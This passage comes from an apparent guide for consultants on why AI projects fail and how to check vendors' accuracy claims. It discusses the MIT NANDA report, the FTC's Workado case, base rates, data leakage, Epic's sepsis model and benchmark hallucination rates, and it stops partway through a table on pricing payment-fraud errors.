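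Estimates of how many AI projects reach production agree more closely than the headline figures. Practitioners reported 45%, Gartner 53%, and S&P's average implies 54%. The three counts start at different points in a project's life and come from different years, so the agreement is partly luck. Kahn cites an exception, a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of pilots never reached production. Kahn misquotes S&P in the next sentence, so a careful consultant would check Capgemini's original before using the figure. For a client with no better information, about half is a reasonable first guess at the chance that a project will go into regular use. These figures don't measure whether the project then earns back its cost.

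### The MIT report and its 95%

On 18 August 2025, Estrada (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *MIT report* that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. NANDA, the project that produced the report, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and develops technical standards for AI agents. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet fell that week, which Kahn links to the report and to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a bubble in AI start-ups.

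The 95% figure counts all organisations except the 5 in every 100 that had successfully put a custom or task-specific generative AI tool into production. About 60 in every 100 had evaluated such tools, and 20 had piloted one.

| Denominator | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 organisations | 5 | 5% |
| The 60 that evaluated custom tools | 5 | 8% |
| The 20 that piloted one | 5 | 25% |

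About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the headline to blaming failed marriages on people who have never been on a date. MIT NANDA itself makes the mistake, writing in one place that 95% of organisations get "zero return" and in another that 5% of pilots earn millions, although the funnel supports neither statement. The 5% figure also excludes general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of the organisations had deployed, and the personal AI tools that employees at more than 90% of the organisations regularly used for work.

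To count as a success, a custom tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin considers this a high bar, since a tool that broke even would miss it. Penn, in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, adds that the researchers observed for only six months, so a project that first produced such an effect in its second year would also count as a failure. But a tool counted as a success if users or executives remarked on such an effect, and nobody had to show accounts. The strict threshold lowers the measured success rate and the reliance on people's impressions may raise it, so it's hard to say which way the 5% is biased.

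The sample was also smaller than press coverage indicated. Estrada reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin points out that the report is based on interviews at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses. Five percent of 52 is between two and three organisations. If three succeeded, the measured rate is 5.8%, and the Wilson interval introduced earlier gives a range of 2% to 16% for the true rate. Goedecke, a blogger who read the report closely, suspects that the figure used only some of the 52 interviews, which would widen the interval.

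The critics' corrected figure is no more certain. About ten of the 52 organisations (20%) had pilots, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. "A quarter of pilots succeed" describes the funnel better than "95% fail", but a consultant who quotes it to a client as a known rate is also overpromising. Both intervals also assume a random sample, but companies that agree to discuss their AI projects are not a random sample.

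MIT NANDA also advises companies to buy tools instead of building them, but the numbers behind this advice are even less reliable. In the report, about 67% of tools from outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of tools that companies built themselves. Estrada wrote that in-house tools succeeded only one-third as often, which would mean 22%. The report's own figures also don't fit its funnel, which gives an overall rate of 25%. If every pilot belonged to one of the two groups, the overall rate would have to be between 33% and 67%, unless the report uses two definitions of deployment.

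Elsewhere in the report, almost the same two numbers appear as shares of all deployments, which is a different quantity. MIT NANDA also admits that it lacks precise data on how many projects companies attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The percentages could rest on as few as three successes, two bought and one built, which would give shares of exactly two-thirds and one-third, but this is a guess because the report gives no counts.

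The authors have a reasonable case on some points. They describe their figures as "directionally accurate", warn that definitions of success varied between organisations, and concede that companies that buy tools may differ in other ways from those that build them. They also had reason to leave out ChatGPT, because a company takes a larger risk when it commissions a custom tool than when it pays for subscriptions. Aditya Challapally, the lead author, told Estrada that companies were often reluctant to share failure rates, which suggests that the true success rate may be lower than the measured one. The report's main argument is that custom tools fail because they don't remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works, which the authors call the learning gap, and this could be right even if the 95% figure is useless.

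The same argument favours technology that the authors work on. Wiblin notes that all four were developing or selling AI agent systems, and the report names NANDA as part of the solution. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, calls the report clickbait and complains that readers had to fill in a form to get it. Kahn also raises the possible incentive but sees no sign that the researchers skewed their results. Some critics have interests of their own. Arnon, in *MIT's 95% AI failure rate is wrong*, fairly objects that many pilots are experiments nobody meant to deploy, but works for a company that sells to AI vendors.

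The interviews are more useful than the percentages for understanding expectations. One corporate lawyer's firm spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but the lawyer kept using ChatGPT for drafts because the tool's summaries were rigid. Employees rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle to expanding pilots, followed by concern about model quality. MIT NANDA suggests that people who use a good chatbot every day become less tolerant of a clumsy company system. If so, some expectation gaps arise because users are accustomed to a product that works well, and a vendor could disappoint them without having promised anything.

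### What practitioners blame

Kalinowski and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on expectations. They recruited practitioners through partner companies and social media between January and April 2022, and 188 people in 25 countries completed the questionnaire. Data scientists were the largest group. The researchers listed several activities involved in defining what a system must do and asked which were most difficult.

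| Activity | Share who called it among the most difficult |
|---|---|
| Managing customer expectations | 67% |
| Aligning requirements with data | 57% |
| Resolving conflicts | 39% |
| Managing changing requirements | 36% |
| Selecting metrics | 34% |
| Eliciting and analysing requirements | 29% |

The paper reports a confidence interval of 66.6% to 67.0% for the top answer, which is far too narrow for a survey of fewer than 200 people. It seems to measure how precisely the software averaged its 1,000 simulated samples. An ordinary confidence interval would be about 60% to 73%, still a majority. But respondents chose from a list, and people tick more problems on a list than they would name unprompted. The respondents also came mostly from Europe and South America, where the researchers had contacts.

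A second question avoided that prompting by asking practitioners to describe, in their own words, the problems that most often make a whole project fail. The researchers analysed the first answer each person gave. Among 139 answers, difficulty in understanding the problem was by far the most common, followed by trouble with data quality and with managing expectations. Misunderstanding the problem is a separate fault from mismanaging expectations, because a developer who builds a detector for the wrong kind of fraud will disappoint even a client with modest hopes.

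*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* reviewed 50 studies, published between 2010 and 2022, that had interviewed or surveyed more than 4,758 practitioners in all. Unrealistic expectations appeared in 17 of the studies, the same number as poor data quality and vague problem specifications. Testing and inadequate tools appeared in 19 each. The studies had different aims, and one about software architecture might not have covered clients' expectations at all. The researchers therefore warn that a problem may have been present even where a study didn't mention it. The count shows that the complaint is common in the literature, but it can't be used to estimate the share of projects that suffer from unrealistic expectations.

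Data scientists in these studies also met inflated ideas inside their own companies, where they struggled to explain to managers, designers and requirements engineers what models could do. Practitioners blamed this on a lack of knowledge about AI, which they also blamed for customers' refusal to pay for improving a model after delivery. Some customers thought they were paying for programming and saw no reason to fund experiments.

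RAND's interviewees put much of the blame on leaders. The first cause in RAND's newsletter summary is that people in the organisation misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve. According to the report, many leaders are also unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their data. It recommends that leaders commit each team to one problem for at least a year and learn which problems AI can't yet solve. Interviewees also described technical staff choosing projects badly and organisations investing too little in infrastructure.

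In this evidence, "expectations" covers time and cost as well as performance. A leader who expects data cleaning to take a month, when it takes a year, is wrong about time even if the finished model performs as promised. Customers who refuse to pay for maintenance are wrong about cost. The expectation gap concerns only performance, so it accounts for only part of what practitioners complain about, and none of these studies separates that part from the rest. Teaching clients only about accuracy would leave the other misunderstandings in place.

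Researchers can also watch projects as they happen instead of relying on people's memories of why they failed. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford and two colleagues worked alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Karunakaran as placing the trouble in the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. This is consistent with misunderstanding being a leading cause of failure, since people form their ideas of a system in those first conversations. The evidence is limited, though, because the study covered one company's in-house systems and the researchers sat with the developers.

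### Whether expectations are really to blame

Nearly all the people quoted on why projects fail build systems themselves. RAND interviewed data scientists and engineers, most of Kalinowski's respondents had technical or project roles, and the *Meta-Summary* excluded studies that had questioned only non-technical people. A developer whose project failed has a reason to remember the client's demands as unrealistic, while the client might remember a confident sales pitch or a developer who never learned how the business worked.

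People in other positions blame different causes. Executives in MIT NANDA's research tended to blame regulation or the quality of the models, Estrada writes. MIT NANDA's researchers, who build systems that learn, blamed a lack of learning. S&P's respondents, a mix of IT and business staff, most often named low confidence in accuracy and tight budgets (29% each), followed by resistance from staff and customers and a shortage of skills. Low confidence in accuracy could reflect an earlier promise that wasn't met, or just an inaccurate model. Practitioners in many countries give similar answers, which is some evidence that the problem is real, but they also share the same position in the project.

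The definition of failure also makes it harder to tell how much unmet expectations explain. Kalinowski and colleagues counted a project as a failure if it never led to a released product, or if somebody cancelled it for not providing "the expected results". Under the second condition, raising the client's expectations can turn a success into a failure even if the system stays the same. If the insurer cancels its 80% detector because it expected 95%, the promise caused the failure. But if the detector catches only 30%, fewer than the investigators find unaided, the insurer should cancel it whatever anyone promised, and the developer may still describe the client as disappointed.

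Hindsight distorts these accounts too. Expecting 90% recall looks unrealistic if the system reaches 60%, but sensibly ambitious if it reaches 92%. Interviewers who ask only about failures never hear from clients whose high expectations were met. To learn whether high expectations raise the risk of failure, researchers would have to record clients' expectations before work begins, then follow the projects whether they succeed or fail.

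S&P found that 54% of companies with below-average rates of abandoned projects considered the availability of data when choosing what to work on, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. The companies that abandoned fewer projects also considered slightly more factors on average, 4.9 against 4.2. This favours the explanation that projects fail when the data can't support them. It is also consistent with inflated expectations, since a manager who thinks AI can do anything has little reason to ask about data, but S&P did not measure what managers thought AI could do.

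The companies with more failures were also 36% more likely than the whole sample to report resistance from staff as a concern, and 41% more likely to report resistance from customers. S&P infers that many companies had explained the value of AI badly or applied it to the wrong tasks. But the failures could just as well have caused the resistance, because employees who have seen several projects fail have good reason to resist another.

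S&P blames the rise in abandoned projects on pressure to deliver generative AI quickly, and writes that results have fallen short of companies' "lofty expectations". Its data support this only loosely. Companies that considered speed of delivery when choosing projects did not have noticeably different failure rates. Companies also underestimated how fast they would adopt the technology, even if they expected too much from it. In late 2023, 47% expected to have deployed generative AI by the end of 2024, and 60% had done so.

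Many cancelled projects are not failures in any useful sense. Suppose an insurer has ten AI ideas, three of which would work. A pilot costs $50,000, a full deployment costs another $500,000, and each system that works earns $1 million. Two managers each pilot all ten ideas, but one cancels the seven weak ones and deploys three, while the other deploys all ten. The first makes a $1 million profit despite cancelling 70% of the projects, and the second loses $2.5 million.

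| | Cancels weak pilots | Deploys everything |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Deployments | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Earnings | $3 million | $3 million |
| Result | $1 million gain | $2.5 million loss |
| Share abandoned before production | 70% | 0% |

The manager who made money has a terrible record if we count only abandoned projects. Hulbert, a practitioner quoted by Channel Dive on corporate AI pilots, similarly says from experience that it can take several attempts to design a good pilot, and that the right decision is sometimes to throw one away and start again with what the team has learned. The average company in S&P's survey scrapped 46% of its trials. Some of those decisions must have been sensible, while others wasted months of work, but S&P did not ask respondents to distinguish between them.

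The insurer's accounts in the example would be the same whatever the consultant had said beforehand. If the consultant said that perhaps three pilots in ten would lead to a working system, the seven cancelled pilots are an expected expense of finding out which ideas work. After a promise of ten working systems, the same cancellations are broken promises, and the insurer may stop before it reaches the three ideas that work.

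## How to check a published accuracy claim

A client can weed out some doomed projects before paying for a pilot, by checking the figure that made the project look attractive. Seven questions catch most of the ways in which a correct figure can mislead:

1. Which measure is it: accuracy, precision, recall or something else?
2. Whose data did the testers use, and how do those data differ from the client's?
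3. What share of the test cases were positive, and what share will be positive in use?
4. What would the present process, or a trivial rule, have scored on the same cases?
5. Who ran the test, and what do they gain from a good result?
6. How much work did people put in to get the result, for instance by cleaning records or tuning the model?
7. Which version of the model did they test, and is it the one on sale?

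A vendor who ran a careful test can answer all seven questions on one page. If the vendor can't, the product may still be good, but the client has little reason to rely on the published accuracy figure.

### Workado's 98%

Asking the first two questions would have been enough to expose a claim that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged in 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the Arizona company Workado offered a tool, at $49 a month for unlimited use, that marks which sentences in a text were probably written by AI. On its website, Workado promised 98% accuracy, in places 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

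Students in Norway built the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The students tested the model on new academic text, new non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado took the 98.3% accuracy for academic text and advertised it to marketers and copywriters without running its own test. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

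The students appear to have done nothing wrong. They disclosed what the model was for and where it performed poorly, and the overpromising began when a company reused one of their numbers for a different kind of text.

The FTC's press release also misquoted the 53%, which is a recall, as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts and both figures come from the same test, a detector with 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% recall must have cleared about 96% of the human texts, where a coin would have cleared 50%. The coin comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will notice that AI wrote the copy. But for an editor screening freelance articles, the detector would miss nearly half of the AI-written ones and wrongly accuse only about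 one honest writer in 25.

The commissioners voted 3–0 to make the settlement final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and, according to the watchdog Truth in Advertising, did not have to pay any money. General law already required vendors to have evidence for their advertising claims. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado may not make any claim about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must also email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

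The order also lists the test records that Workado must keep, and any client could copy the list into an email to a vendor. The company has to document where its test data came from, what share belonged to each class, how it kept training and test data from overlapping, and why the test data suit the expected use. It must also keep any test that contradicts its claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a further duty to post the evidence on the company's website, but the order contains no such provision, so clients still have to ask for the evidence.

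### One detector at three base rates

Suppose a vendor's claim of 98% accuracy holds on the client's documents. The detector catches 98% of the positive documents and clears 98% of the negative ones, and the client uses it to screen 10,000 documents.

| | 50% positive | 5% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive documents | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Positives it flags | 4,900 | 490 | 98 |
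| Negatives it flags | 100 | 190 | 198 |
| Precision | 98% | 72% | 33% |

The accuracy is 98% in every column. At a base rate of 5%, 490 of the 680 flags are right, and at 1%, only 98 of 296. For any detector, with recall $r$, base rate $b$ and a share $f$ of negatives that it wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

With a false positive rate $f$ of 2%, half of all flags are wrong once the base rate falls to 2%. A vendor who tests on equal numbers of positive and negative cases can truthfully report a precision of 98% to a client who will see 33% because only 1% of their cases are positive.

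To use the formula, the client needs the recall and the share of negatives that are wrongly flagged, which an accuracy figure alone does not provide. The client also needs its own base rate, which it may not know. An insurer can count the fraudulent claims it caught but not the ones it paid, so it should calculate the precision at the lowest and highest base rates it considers plausible.

A precision of 33% may be good enough, because the client's staff would check 296 flagged documents to find 98 of the 100 positives instead of reading all 10,000. Low precision does harm if the client expected nearly every flag to be right and planned to reject flagged documents automatically.

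### Leakage in published research

All this arithmetic starts from a measured recall, which data leakage can unintentionally inflate. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan found 20 papers, across 17 fields from medicine to computer security, in which researchers had reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Together these papers identified errors in 329 studies, and leakage occurred in every field. The 2023 journal version gives 294 studies, while Kapoor and Narayanan's website listed 648 in 30 fields by May 2024. They describe their count as a lower bound. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the studies weren't chosen at random.

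Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. The table shows how they could occur in a test of the insurer's fraud detector.

| Type of leakage | How it could happen with insurance claims |
|---|---|
| No test set | The vendor scores the detector on the claims it learned from |
| Joint preparation | Developers fill gaps in all the records together, before setting test claims aside |
| Joint choice of inputs | Developers look at the test claims when deciding which fields to use |
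| Duplicates | One claim appears in both sets under two reference numbers |
| Illegitimate inputs | One field records a call to the insurer's lawyers, who come in only after somebody suspects fraud |
| Data from the future | The detector learns from 2025 claims and sits its test on claims from 2023 |
| Related cases | Claims from the same fraud ring appear in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test cases | The vendor drops the claims on which investigators disagreed |

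The way a study is set up can inflate its reported accuracy. One published study predicted high blood pressure using patients' blood pressure medication as an input. Another tested a model on tissue samples from patients whose other samples were in its training data, although it was meant for new patients. A study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

Kapoor and Narayanan then tried to reproduce research on predicting civil wars. Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Four of these papers contained leakage. In three, it came from how the researchers had filled in missing values. If the software that estimates a missing value can use information from the test cases, the estimate may reveal something about the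 answer. The fourth paper used stand-ins for civil war itself as inputs, and its models reached nearly perfect accuracy. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

These papers did compare their models with a baseline, but the leaks favoured the complex models, so the results were wrong. A client who asks what a simple method scored therefore also needs to ask how the developers kept the test cases separate from the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan found that none of the errors was visible in the papers' text, so closer reading would not have caught them. They propose that researchers fill in an information sheet arguing why each type of leakage is absent, and a vendor could do the same.

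The survey covers academic research, and leakage may be more or less common in commercial products. Vendors have no peer reviewers and more reason to welcome a high score. But they find out sooner when a model fails in use, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention limited live deployment as a common way to catch leakage in business. In such a deployment, the lawyers' field in the table would still be empty when a new claim arrived, so the detector's performance would drop at once.

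### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also pass an honest test and then do worse elsewhere. The best-documented case is the first version of the Epic sepsis tool mentioned earlier, which Epic developed and tested on 405,000 patient encounters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the tool's scores against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

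Epic promised in its information sheet that its sepsis model would have an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that about one alert in eight was correct.

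Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, objecting that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do first. The objection to the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have meant even more missed cases and would not have changed the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the study did not show how well a tuned model would have done.

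Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that only 7% of sepsis patients were missed by clinicians but caught by the model. Since 7% of roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis is about 190, Epic and the researchers seem to be quoting the same result, Epic as a large number of patients and the researchers as a small percentage.

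The gap between 0.76 and 0.63 has several possible causes. One is distribution shift, since Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's data. Another is that the two analyses defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who conceded that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but objected that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

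Something close to leakage may also have contributed. The first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An alert is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient for sepsis. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that a score for the model fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

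*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic's figure of 0.76 falls within that range, so it was credible for some hospitals and far too high for others.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital tunes on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, using the scores it produced during live operation. The study applied the same definition of sepsis at every site and set each site's threshold to give 60% recall.

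| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These results isolate the effect of distribution shift better than the 2021 study, because the patients changed while the definition and the method of testing stayed the same. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate, which by itself would lower precision. Precision was still higher there than in Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients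 have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with more complicated patients.

The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, since the model cannot score them reliably. In Michigan that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A recall of 60% among the rest means the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Clients should ask which cases the testers excluded and who will handle such cases once the system is running.

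Precision also depends on what the testers count. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, but the table treats each hospital stay as one case. If testers count each score separately, and treat an alert as correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%. A manager deciding which patients to put on a watch list needs the per-stay figure, while one worried about how often nurses will see alerts needs something closer to the per-score figure.

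The favourable results also came from a model that all four health systems had tuned on their own records before switching it on, and the researchers could not assess how it performs without tuning. Doctors saw the model's alerts during the test, and an alert may have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived.

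Epic's own tests of the second version had given an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, and this time the outside results agreed. The second version also beat the first at every site. A hospital that rejected the second version because of the 2021 headlines would have underestimated it. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so anyone who quotes a figure for "the Epic sepsis model" needs to say which version it describes.

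### A 59% hallucination rate

Buyers of general-purpose language models mostly see benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of tasks given to many models. Independent testers publish many of these scores, which settles who ran the test but not what it measured. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. A reader could easily take this to mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

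The firm's definition, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is narrower:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or an admission that it did not know. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra answers 68% of the questions correctly, as Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier leader in accuracy, did. The table compares it with an imaginary model that knows much less but guesses less often.

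| Out of 1,000 questions | GPT-6.2 Astra, at 68% accuracy | Imaginary weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 200 |
| Wrong | 189 | 240 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 131 | 560 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 19% | 24% |

The weaker model gives more false answers even though its hallucination rate is about half as high. GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong on about a fifth of these questions, and probably on a smaller share of the questions ordinary users ask, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed, so a client should not compare scores from the old and new question sets.

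The 59% rate is still a useful warning for some clients. If a customer asks about an obscure policy clause and an insurer's chatbot cannot answer correctly, the insurer would much rather it say so than invent an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on the same benchmark. It also had the best net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, although it was not among the top three for accuracy. The more accurate model may be the better choice for a researcher who checks every answer anyway.

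A scoring rule can also make a model look worse than a client would judge it. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led GDP.pdf, a benchmark of professional document analysis, with a score of 33.2%. A model passes a task only if its response meets every criterion experts set. If each task had twelve criteria and a model had an independent 91% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 32% of the tasks. A client who read the score as "two-thirds of the work is wrong" might reject a system whose drafts need about one correction each.

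### When a benchmark score should change a decision

A benchmark score is useful to a client if a different score would have changed the client's choice, which is most often true when the client is drawing up a shortlist. For example, an insurer can't use a public benchmark to predict its fraud detector's recall, because no public benchmark contains the insurer's own claims. But the scores can help it decide which two or three models to try first on its own data.

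A ranking is more useful when its tasks are closer to the client's work. An insurer that wants summaries of injury claims learns more from a benchmark of reasoning over long medical records than from an index that averages coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis lists several specialised benchmarks, including one of this kind. A law firm could look at a set of 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey, which gives a model no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Those tasks are private, so they are less likely to have leaked into training data. If a benchmark has both public and private questions, the client can compare a model's scores on the two. On the knowledge benchmark that reports a hallucination rate, 86 models scored almost the same on both, so there is little sign that they had memorised the public questions.

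Price is another reason to consult a benchmark. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra in the overall index, at about 15% of the cost per task. A saving of that size justifies trying the cheaper model first, even if the two differ somewhat on the client's own documents.

The client should record the model's full name, effort setting and the date with every score. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the overall index but three points lower on the coding index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often in one test. A client who used the old model for that kind of question could be worse off after upgrading. Vendors also revise their figures. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published results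 after launch and was still changing others.

Before warning a client off a task because a model failed at it a year ago, a consultant should look up what current models score.

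## How to agree with a client on a performance target

Published scores can help a client choose two or three models to try, but they don't tell it how well a model must perform to be worth using. That depends on the client's business. To agree on a target, the client and the consultant need to work out:

- what performance the client expects, and where that figure came from
- what decision the model's output will feed
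- what each kind of error costs
- how well the present process does
- what the client's data can support

The client's staff can supply most of the answers before anybody builds a model, but getting those answers is hard. In a survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, practitioners most often picked managing customer expectations as a difficult part of defining a system. Alves (2024), in *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, analysed responses from 72 practitioners and found that data scientists do most of the work of defining systems, mainly through interviews and workshops. The person who negotiates the target is therefore often the one who has to meet it, which is a reason to aim low.

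### Where the client's figure came from

For *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists who analyse data for clients in companies, government and universities. Some had joined projects at the start, but often the client had already chosen a technique, collected the data, decided which number it wanted, or tried the analysis and failed. A client that has paid for years of data expects to find something valuable in it, and one that has failed at an analysis may expect an expert to finish it quickly.

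Clients who ask for a particular technique may have heard only about its successes. Kross and Guo give the example of a laboratory head who has heard about deep learning and wants to use it to detect a type of cancer cell. One interviewee, who works with medical researchers, said that hype leads people to expect glamorous results and that they are disappointed when these don't come. Some interviewees therefore offer to try a simpler method first. A poor result from the simpler method warns the client early, and with little work, that the complex one may also fail, though it doesn't prove that it would.

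All ten interviewees questioned clients about the underlying problem before starting the analysis, which one called looking for the "question under the question". One asks medical researchers to lay out the tables they would like in their paper. A consultant could do the same for a performance target by drawing the four-cell table from the insurance example and asking the client to fill in numbers it would be satisfied with. A client who writes down 95 frauds caught, 5 missed and no false alarms has specified the target much more precisely than one who asks for "95% accuracy".

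Expectations can also come from products made with far larger budgets. Two language-learning start-ups interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* found that users wanted translations at least as good as Google Translate's. Neither company had the data or computing power to match that, and both reduced the scope of their products.

Sometimes the client is wrong about its own customers. At a shopping company in the same study, managers believed that people browse wedding dresses, then honeymoons, then children's products, and they wanted a model to predict when a customer was starting this sequence. The data team couldn't find the pattern. It had no confirmed examples to check predictions against, and it suspected that the sequence was less common than the managers thought. If someone had asked the managers what their belief was based on, the team might have looked through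 some customer histories before trying to build the model.

The client also needs to hear what the consultant expects. The Batch's *How to Build AI Startups Part 3*, a letter by the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, warns that customers used to ordinary software may be surprised that nobody knows in advance how accurate the system will be. They may also be surprised that developers can need an expensive round of data collection and then come back for more data several times. Ng advises telling customers this before the project starts and reminding them throughout. His advice comes from experience, and nobody seems to have tested whether it gives clients more accurate expectations.

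Whom the consultant asks also matters. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers who spent four years with developers at a fashion company compared two projects by the same team. The successful project was a tool for distributing products to shops, and the developers could consult about ten specialists who had the same boss and did essentially the same task. The failed project, meant to raise sales relative to payroll costs, involved nearly 200 store managers who reported to different people, ran very different shops and considered the measure peripheral to their work. Two projects can't show which of these differences mattered. But managers of such different shops probably also disagree about which errors are serious, so a target agreed with two or three of them may mean little to the rest. The researchers suggest that the company could have started with the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores.

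### What the output is for

A model can be good enough for one decision but not for another. A property company interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* had models that were not accurate enough to satisfy consumers but were adequate for checking that its reports on properties complied with regulations. A consultant would have needed to ask the company how accurate the models had to be for each use.

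A model can also meet its target without serving the target's purpose. The shopping company adjusted its recommendations to get more clicks, and the model began recommending blurry pictures and "weird" content, which people clicked on but had no use for.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that a performance target always contains value judgements. Somebody has to choose the measures, decide how to weigh them against each other, pick the data, and set the acceptable level. Accuracy, for instance, gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a healthy mole flagged by mistake, so anyone who sets an accuracy target accepts that weighting, even though few people believe the two errors are equally bad.

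Vogelsang and Borg recommend asking clients whether false alarms and missed cases are equally bad. Most will say no. A useful next question is how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case. Putting a price on each kind of error helps them answer.

### Pricing the errors in payment fraud

Suppose a company processes 100,000 payments a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. Each fraud costs the company $400, and each employee review of a payment costs $5. Two vendors offer models that flag payments for review, and the reviewers block every fraudulent payment they check.

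| | Model A | Model B | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
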